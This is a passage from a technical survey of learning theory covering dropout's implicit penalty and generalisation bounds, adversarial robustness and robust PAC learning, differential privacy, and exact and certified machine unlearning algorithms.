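For example, suppose a linear model has one input of unit variance and two units, each kept with probability 1/2. The units' contributions $c_1$ and $c_2$ must add up to the correct slope, 2. Since $(1-\theta)/\theta = 1$, the penalty is $c_1^2 + c_2^2$.

With an even split, $(1,1)$, the slope is 4 when both units are on, because the output is divided by 1/2. It is 2 when one unit is on and 0 when neither is. These outcomes have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and squared errors 4, 0 and 4, so the penalty, which is the average squared error, is 2. With an uneven split, $(2,0)$, the slope is either 4 or 0, so the squared error is always 4. Dropout therefore favours dividing the slope between the units.

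The penalty also shrinks the total slope. If the contributions no longer have to add up to 2, splitting a total slope $s$ evenly gives a penalized loss of $(2-s)^2 + s^2/2$, which is smallest at $s=4/3$. The penalty is useful only if it improves results on new data.

Mianjy and colleagues proved that the product $\|u_i\|\,\|v_i\|$ is the same for every unit at any global optimum. They also showed that if the dropout rate is small enough, every local minimum is global, so SGD does not get trapped in a bad one.

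### When dropout helps on new data

A penalty on the weights does not automatically guarantee low population risk. In *Dropout*, Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) looked for such guarantees in two settings. Their proofs use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. If a family cannot fit them well, low empirical risk is unlikely to be due to luck.

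The first setting was matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a table, such as the ratings users would give to films they have not seen. The model describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers, and dropout switches off the same positions in both lists. The resulting penalty favours tables that a few patterns can explain. If no entry is too unlikely to appear in the sample, the gap between population and empirical risk shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, and a smaller penalty at the solution gives a tighter bound on this gap.

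Arora and colleagues tested this on 10 million film ratings from the MovieLens website. With lists of 70 numbers, ordinary SGD finished with a test error of 0.832, while dropout reached 0.776 when it switched off 30% of the positions. Even when the researchers used the test data to choose the best moment to stop SGD, its error was 0.790.

The second setting was a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a single output and squared loss. Here the dropout penalty is proportional to

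$$\sum_i u_i^2 a_i^2,$$

where $u_i$ is a unit's outgoing weight and $a_i^2$ is the average square of its output. The network's total activity, $\sum_i |u_i| a_i$, is at most some number $\alpha$, and a smaller penalty allows a smaller $\alpha$ for a network of fixed width. If the outputs are cut off at $-1$ and $1$, then with high probability the population risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most about

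$$16\alpha\sqrt{\frac{r}{\beta n}} + 12\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The number $\beta$, at most 1/2, measures how much of the signal always passes through a ReLU. The guarantee assumes that $\beta$ is not close to zero. For data without negative values, such as images, Arora and colleagues removed this assumption by randomly reversing the signs of whole training inputs.

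The bound is too loose to certify a typical image classifier. A network that usually outputs 1 or $-1$ must have an $\alpha$ of at least about 1. With 60,000 images that vary in all 784 pixel directions, and the best possible $\beta$, the first term is about 2.6, which is more than the squared error of 1 from always answering 0.

The bound does predict the trend correctly. In experiments that distinguished handwritten 4s from 7s, a higher dropout rate gave a smaller gap between training and test error at every width, and a smaller value of $\alpha/\sqrt n$. The higher rate also spread the work more evenly among the units. At a fixed dropout rate, these effects weakened as the network grew wider.

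The result also depends on the type of network. In a deep linear network with one output, dropout only rescales the final function, as in the example with two units, so it gives little protection against overfitting.

These theorems do not show that training will actually find a good network. Mianjy and Arora (2020), in *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training*, turned to the training process for ReLU networks of the form

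$$f(x;W) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x).$$

They fixed the output weights $a_i$ and trained only the hidden layer, using SGD with dropout and the logistic loss, a common loss for classification. They also limited the size of each unit's incoming weights, as is common in practice.

### Lazy training and adversarial examples

The factor $1/\sqrt m$ has an important effect in very wide networks. Each weight may need to move only slightly from its starting value for the network to fit the data, because many small changes add up. The network then behaves almost like its linear approximation around the starting weights $W_0$:

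$$f(x;W) \approx f(x;W_0) + \langle \nabla_W f(x;W_0),\, W-W_0\rangle.$$

Theorists call this lazy training. The approximation is linear in the weights, so a convex loss remains convex and the standard guarantees for SGD apply again.

Arora's 2022 paper "Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training" describes a conflict between lazy training and robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. A linear classifier shows how a small change can have a large effect. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs with weights of $0.01$ or $-0.01$, and answers yes if the weighted sum is positive. An attacker who moves every input by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the sum reduces it by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2$. If the sum was 1, it becomes $-1$ and the answer changes to no.

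Practical networks often move far from their starting weights and learn new features, so a theorem about lazy training does not prove that they are vulnerable. The evidence that they are vulnerable comes from experiments. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) recount in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that attacks on image classifiers became a major research topic after 2013, and that stronger attacks later broke many of the proposed defences. The most successful defence in practice has been adversarial training, which also trains the model on altered inputs. If this training continues for too long, robustness on new data can get worse while robustness on the training data still improves. Smooth alternatives to the ReLU can work better with adversarial training.

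Hanneke and Shaeiri asked whether robustness inherently requires more data. In their setting, the learner knows which changes the attacker can make to each input, and a prediction counts as correct only if it stays correct under all of them. The complexity of a family of classifiers is its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the family is perfectly robust, a learner can reach a robust error of $\epsilon$ with about

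$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

examples, up to a constant factor, where $\delta$ is again the probability of failure. This is the same as for ordinary learning in the worst case. If no classifier is perfectly robust, the denominator becomes $\epsilon^2$, again as in ordinary learning.

Choosing the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training data can fail even when a perfect classifier exists. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead train a classifier this way on every subset of the data and combine the resulting classifiers by vote. When a perfect classifier exists, any classifier trained on an example must be correct on that example under every allowed change, so only classifiers not trained on it can get it wrong. By counting these mistakes, they showed that the method makes at most $60d$ robust errors when each example in turn is left out and predicted from the rest, however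 many examples there are.

The 2026 theorem is consistent with the 2022 result because it shows that some learner can be robust with no more data, while the 2022 paper concerns a particular way of training networks. The exact voting method is impractical, because $m$ examples have $2^m$ subsets. For particular distributions of data, robustness can still require more examples.

The theorem offers no protection against data poisoning, the corruption of training data to damage the model trained on it, because it assumes that every training example is a genuine sample from the source. Without that assumption, even a simple average is easy to manipulate. If 99 values are 0 and an attacker sets the hundredth to 1,000, the average becomes 10.

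## Privacy and the deletion of training data, from 2018

An average that jumps from 0 to 10 because of one value also gives that value away, since anyone who knows the other 99 can work out the hundredth. Differential privacy prevents this by making the output random enough to hide any one person's contribution. An algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$P[\mathcal{A}(S)\in E] \le e^{\epsilon}\,P[\mathcal{A}(S')\in E] + \delta$$

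for every set of outputs $E$ and any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one person's data. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, an output that has a probability of 10% with someone's data has a probability between about 9.0% and 11.1% without it. A positive $\delta$ allows a small extra difference. The usual method is to add Gaussian noise in proportion to the most that one person can change the result.

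In 2018 Arora, Vladimir Braverman and Jalaj Upadhyay published "Differentially private robust low-rank approximation", which *A Framework for Private Matrix Analysis* (2020) cites. Low-rank approximation replaces a large table with one built from a few patterns, as PCA does. In 2019 Arora and Upadhyay published a paper on private graph sparsification, which replaces a network with one that has fewer links.

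Noise is a particular problem for large models because, if each of $d$ parameters receives its own noise, the total length of the noise grows like $\sqrt d$. Arora's 2022 work with Bassily, Guzmán, Menart and Ullah avoids this for generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. These models use an input only through a weighted sum of its measurements, and a suitable random matrix can compress the inputs to far fewer numbers while roughly preserving such sums. A private algorithm then trains on the compressed data, and the transpose of the same matrix turns the result back into a full-sized model. Ullah and Arora later used this method for deletion in *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023).

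### Why deletion is hard

Differential privacy limits in advance how much one person's data can influence a model, but does not remove that influence afterwards. Privacy laws let people demand that their data be deleted, and regulators may expect this to include what a company has learned from the data. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues cite a 2021 case in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete both users' data and the models and algorithms derived from it. Retraining without the deleted data always works, but training a modern model can take weeks and cost millions.

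Deleting a value from an average only requires subtracting it from the sum and dividing by the new count. Deleting an example from the first step of gradient descent is nearly as easy, because the update is an average over the examples. But as Ullah and Arora explain, correcting the first step changes the model, and the second step's gradients were computed at the old model. Every later step therefore depends on the deleted example, even if it never uses that example again.

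Ullah and colleagues set a strict standard for deletion in 2021. Training is random, so retraining twice can give two different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires the right distribution of models. If $\mathbf{A}$ is the training algorithm and $\mathbf{U}$ the unlearning algorithm, then

$$P[\mathbf{U}(\mathbf{A}(S),z)\in E] = P[\mathbf{A}(S\setminus\{z\})\in E]$$

for every dataset $S$, deleted example $z$ and event $E$. The event can involve anything the system saves as well as the model, so a hidden copy of the deleted example would violate the definition.

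### Total variation stability and coupling

The total variation (TV) distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Ullah and colleagues call a training algorithm $\rho$-TV-stable if adding or removing one example changes the distribution of its models by a TV distance of at most $\rho$.

A simple example shows why this helps. Suppose a model outputs 0 or 1 with probability 0.50 each before a deletion, but should output 0 with probability 0.52 and 1 with probability 0.48 after it. The TV distance is 0.02. Drawing a fresh output, as retraining does, would change the answer half the time. Instead, keep every 0, and change a 1 to a 0 with probability 0.04. The probability of 0 is now

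$$0.50 + 0.50\times0.04 = 0.52,$$

exactly as required, but the output changes only 2% of the time.

This procedure is a coupling, a way of drawing from two distributions together so that each keeps its own probabilities. Under any coupling, the probability that the output changes is at least the TV distance, and a maximal coupling reaches this minimum. With a $\rho$-TV-stable algorithm and a maximal coupling, at most a fraction $\rho$ of deletions would require a new model, and the rest would leave the model unchanged. Keeping the model still counts as deletion because retraining could also have produced it, and the coupling gives it the same probability as retraining would.

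TV stability is weaker than privacy. For example, an algorithm that publishes one of 1,000 records at random exposes someone's entire record every time it runs, but it is very stable because removing a record changes its output distribution by a TV distance of only 0.001.

### From training to a deletion request

To make training stable, Ullah and colleagues add Gaussian noise to SGD. At step $t$ the algorithm picks a random batch of $m$ examples, computes their average gradient $g_t$, and updates the model by

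$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(g_t + \theta_t), \qquad \theta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

If no example's gradient is longer than $G$, then $\sigma = 8\sqrt{T}\,G/(n\rho)$ makes $T$ steps $\rho$-TV-stable. The algorithm saves the batch, model, gradient and noise from every step. When someone asks for the deletion of an example, it goes through this record in order:

1. It finds the first step whose batch contained the example. If there is none, the model stays as it is.
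2. It swaps the example for a random one from outside the batch and computes the new average gradient $g'$. This takes only two gradient computations, because the saved average covers the rest of the batch.
3. It takes the saved noisy gradient $\xi = g+\theta$ and compares how likely $\xi$ is under the new Gaussian, centred at $g'$, and the old one, centred at $g$. It keeps $\xi$ with a probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio is above 1.
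4. If it keeps $\xi$, the next model is unchanged, so the following steps are still valid. It moves on to the next batch that contained the example.
5. If it rejects $\xi$, it replaces it with the mirror image $g+g'-\xi$ and retrains from the following step without the deleted example.

Suppose there is one parameter, with $\sigma=1$, and the deletion moves the gradient from 0 to 0.1. If the saved noisy gradient is 0.5, the algorithm keeps it because it is closer to the new centre than to the old one. If it is $-1$, the ratio is $e^{(1-1.21)/2}\approx0.90$, so the algorithm rejects it about 10% of the time and uses its mirror image, $0+0.1-(-1)=1.1$, instead. The mirror images supply exactly the probability that the new distribution is missing, as the changed 1s did in the earlier example.

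Most deletions therefore require little computation. An example appears in about $Tm/n$ batches on average, and the algorithm has to check only those. Retraining is most likely when the deleted example changed a gradient substantially relative to the noise, as an outlier can.

### How accurate and how close to ideal

The accuracy guarantees assume that the loss is convex, that its gradients have bounded length, and that they change gradually as the model changes. Leaving out constants that depend on the loss and the range of allowed models, Ullah and colleagues proved that the excess empirical risk (the average training loss above the best achievable) is at most about

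$$(\rho n)^{-1/2} \quad\text{or}\quad \left(\sqrt d/(\rho n)\right)^{4/5},$$

whichever is smaller. On average, a deletion costs about $\rho$ times as much as training.

The first term comes from a simpler algorithm, which adds no noise but draws only about $\rho n$ examples during training, so any given example is used with probability at most $\rho$. If a deleted example was used, the algorithm retrains from the step that first used it; otherwise, no change is needed. The second term comes from noisy SGD and is better when the model has few parameters.

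The coupling for noisy SGD tests one step at a time, so it is not maximal. The bound on the probability of retraining is $\rho\sqrt T/4$ per deletion, compared with $\rho$ for a maximal coupling. With $T = 400$ steps, the bound is five times as high. To lower the probability to $\rho$, the algorithm must add more noise, which reduces accuracy. Ullah and colleagues reduce this loss of accuracy with an accelerated version of SGD, which needs fewer steps. A maximal coupling would improve the second term to $\sqrt d/(\rho n)$.

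With a million examples, 100 parameters and a target of retraining for 1% of deletions, the simple algorithm's bound is 0.01 and noisy SGD's is about 0.004. A maximal coupling would give a bound of 0.001.

Ullah and colleagues also proved that every $\rho$-TV-stable algorithm has an excess empirical risk of at least about $\min\{1, 1/(\rho n)\}$ on some convex problem. In this example, the bound is 0.0001. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the bound is too weak. They proved a stronger lower bound of about $1/\sqrt{\rho n}$ for problems with very many parameters, but it applies only to algorithms that spread their probability over many models, so it does not cover the simple algorithm.

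### The 2023 sequel and reinforcement learning

Ullah and Arora almost eliminated the loss from imperfect coupling by changing how the algorithm adds noise. They used learning methods that go through the examples once, in random order, and keep a running total of the examples' contributions. A binary tree divides these contributions into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the algorithm adds separate noise to each block. The seventh total, for instance, is the sum of a noisy block of four, a noisy block of two and a noisy single contribution.

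An example belongs to only one block of each size, so with a million examples a deletion directly affects about 20 blocks. The algorithm substitutes the last example for the deleted one, applies the same test as before to each affected block, and retrains from the next example if a test fails. The expected cost of a deletion is about $\rho$ times the cost of training, up to logarithmic factors. The bounds on excess population risk also improve, or cover new cases:

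| Convex problem | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss | $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{n\rho}\right)^{2/3}$ | $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sqrt d}{n\rho}$ |
| Loss with sharp corners | not covered | $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{n\rho}\right)^{1/2}$ |
| Logistic regression and similar models | no separate bound | $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{(n\rho)^{2/3}}$ |

The last row uses the compression method from 2022, so it does not depend on the number of parameters $d$. If $\rho=n^{-1/4}$, the row's second term is no larger than the $1/\sqrt n$ error of ordinary learning. With a million examples, a deletion then takes about 3% as much computation as training, with no loss in the rate of accuracy.

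In *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026) extended the tree to systems that learn by interacting with people, such as a shop's product recommender. Each episode is one user's visit, and unlearning replaces the deleted user with a dummy. The probability of retraining is $\rho\sqrt{2\log_2 T}$ after $T$ episodes, or about 6% for $\rho=0.01$ and a million users. Stability adds a term proportional to $1/\rho$ to the learner's regret, and they proved that some term of this kind is unavoidable.

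The theory covers only problems with a finite list of states and actions. It also assumes that a user's data fully describes how the user would respond to any recommendations. A real shop records only the responses to the recommendations it made, so it may be unable to retrain when a test fails.

All these guarantees assume that deletion requests do not depend on the algorithm's random choices. In practice, people may ask for deletion because of something a published model revealed. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows how to extend guarantees to such requests, with weaker parameters.

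### Approximate and system-aware unlearning

Approximate unlearning, also called certified unlearning, allows the model to differ slightly from a retrained one. Sekhari and colleagues compare a model after deletion with one that never used the deleted data, and require the probability distributions of the two models to satisfy the $(\epsilon,\delta)$ inequality from differential privacy. Their algorithm does not need to keep the training data because it stores summary statistics whose size does not depend on the number of examples, and the person requesting deletion supplies the data to remove.

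An algorithm can also meet this standard by training with differential privacy and ignoring deletion requests. For convex losses, this approach can handle about $n/\sqrt d$ deletions before accuracy suffers, whereas Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm can handle about $n/d^{1/4}$. For a model with $d = 10{,}000$ parameters, their algorithm can handle about ten times as many deletions.

Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, removed the dependence on $d$ for strongly convex losses, which have a single best model. Their algorithm starts from the trained model, optimises it on the remaining data, and adds noise. Since optimisation leads to the same best model from any starting point, a little noise is enough to hide which one was used.

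This can fail when the deleted data are very unlike the rest. Even one such example may have changed the trained model so much that unlearning it takes longer than retraining. This matters because poisoned data are often both unusual and urgent to delete. Allouah and colleagues therefore proposed a training method that limits the influence of unusual examples.

The main drawback of approximate unlearning is that someone has to choose $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that it is hard to know which values protect people adequately, and that a company might choose the exact standard to avoid the risk that one person proves their data is still in a model. Exact unlearning avoids this choice of values but requires much more storage. Cherapanamjeri and others showed in 2025 that exact unlearning for linear classifiers requires keeping the entire dataset.

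In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025), Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan proposed a definition that avoids this requirement. They argue that deletion should be judged by what the system stores, because an attacker who breaks in can take only that. Under their definition, each dataset $S$ must have a subset $S'$, chosen before any deletion requests arrive, such that the system's contents after a deletion look as if it had trained only on what remains of $S'$.

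A support vector machine, for example, separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on the closest points, called support vectors. If the system keeps only these, deleting any other point requires no work. If someone deletes a support vector, the system retrains on the remaining ones. Retraining on all the original data except that point could give a very different boundary, because a point the system had discarded might become a support vector, but the system-aware definition accepts this difference.

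Lu and colleagues proved that the remainder of $S'$ reveals no more about the deleted data than the remainder of $S$ would. Their algorithm for linear classification stores only a small part of a large dataset. The drawback is that the new model may differ from the one that all the remaining data would support, which could matter to people who did not ask for deletion.

None of these definitions guarantees that a model stays accurate after deletions. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of estimating a coin's probability of heads when only heads are deleted. If 100 of the 500 heads in 1,000 flips are deleted, even perfect retraining moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.44.

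### Do the guarantees reach neural networks?

The 2021 proof of exactness does not use convexity, so it also applies to neural networks, as Ullah and colleagues point out. Shortening any gradient that is too long limits the probability of retraining. The accuracy guarantee does not extend to neural networks, so a developer has to measure accuracy by experiment. Storage is another obstacle, because saving a network with a billion parameters at each of 100,000 steps would require storing 100 trillion numbers.

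SISA, an older method by Bourtoule and others, splits the data into parts and trains a separate network on each, so that a deletion affects only one network. It too is exact but lacks an accuracy guarantee.

*Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Yin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to shrink the training record. The method trains one model across many devices and updates it only along a fixed set of random directions. A device can regenerate each direction from a short seed, so it needs to save only a coefficient for each direction instead of the whole model. The method also uses the coupling from the 2021 paper. In experiments that included large language models, unlearning took up to 56.1% less time than retraining. Using a fixed set of directions may limit how good the model can get, and the method cannot delete data from a network already trained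 in the ordinary way.

Most theory of approximate unlearning still concerns models simpler than deep networks, for which the survey *SoK* (2026) describes non-convexity as a key barrier. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), the example that meets every assumption is a linear model, such as logistic regression.

Earlier theory also assumed far fewer parameters than examples. In *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2026), Pandey, Auddy and colleagues removed this assumption for certain convex problems, where one corrective step plus Gaussian noise is enough. In the paper's 2025 version, they say the main remaining challenge is to check their assumptions for transformers, the networks behind large language models.

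Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, gave a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the loss. Their method limits the length of the trained network's parameter vector to $C_0$, then fine-tunes the network on the remaining data for $T$ steps. Each step limits the gradient's length to $C_1$ and adds noise. With step size $\gamma$ and no regularisation, $(\epsilon,\delta)$-unlearning holds if the variance of the noise at each step is

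$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 T}\,(C_0 + C_1\gamma T)^2.$$

With $\epsilon=1$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and the number of steps that makes $\sigma$ smallest, the total noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of about $20\,C_0$, which is 20 times the maximum length of the entire parameter vector. In practice, Koloskova and colleagues use a more precise calculation that needs less noise, and their method beat the existing alternatives in their experiments. Further training on the remaining data can repair the damage from the noise without weakening the guarantee, but the more further training a network needs, the less the method saves over retraining from scratch.
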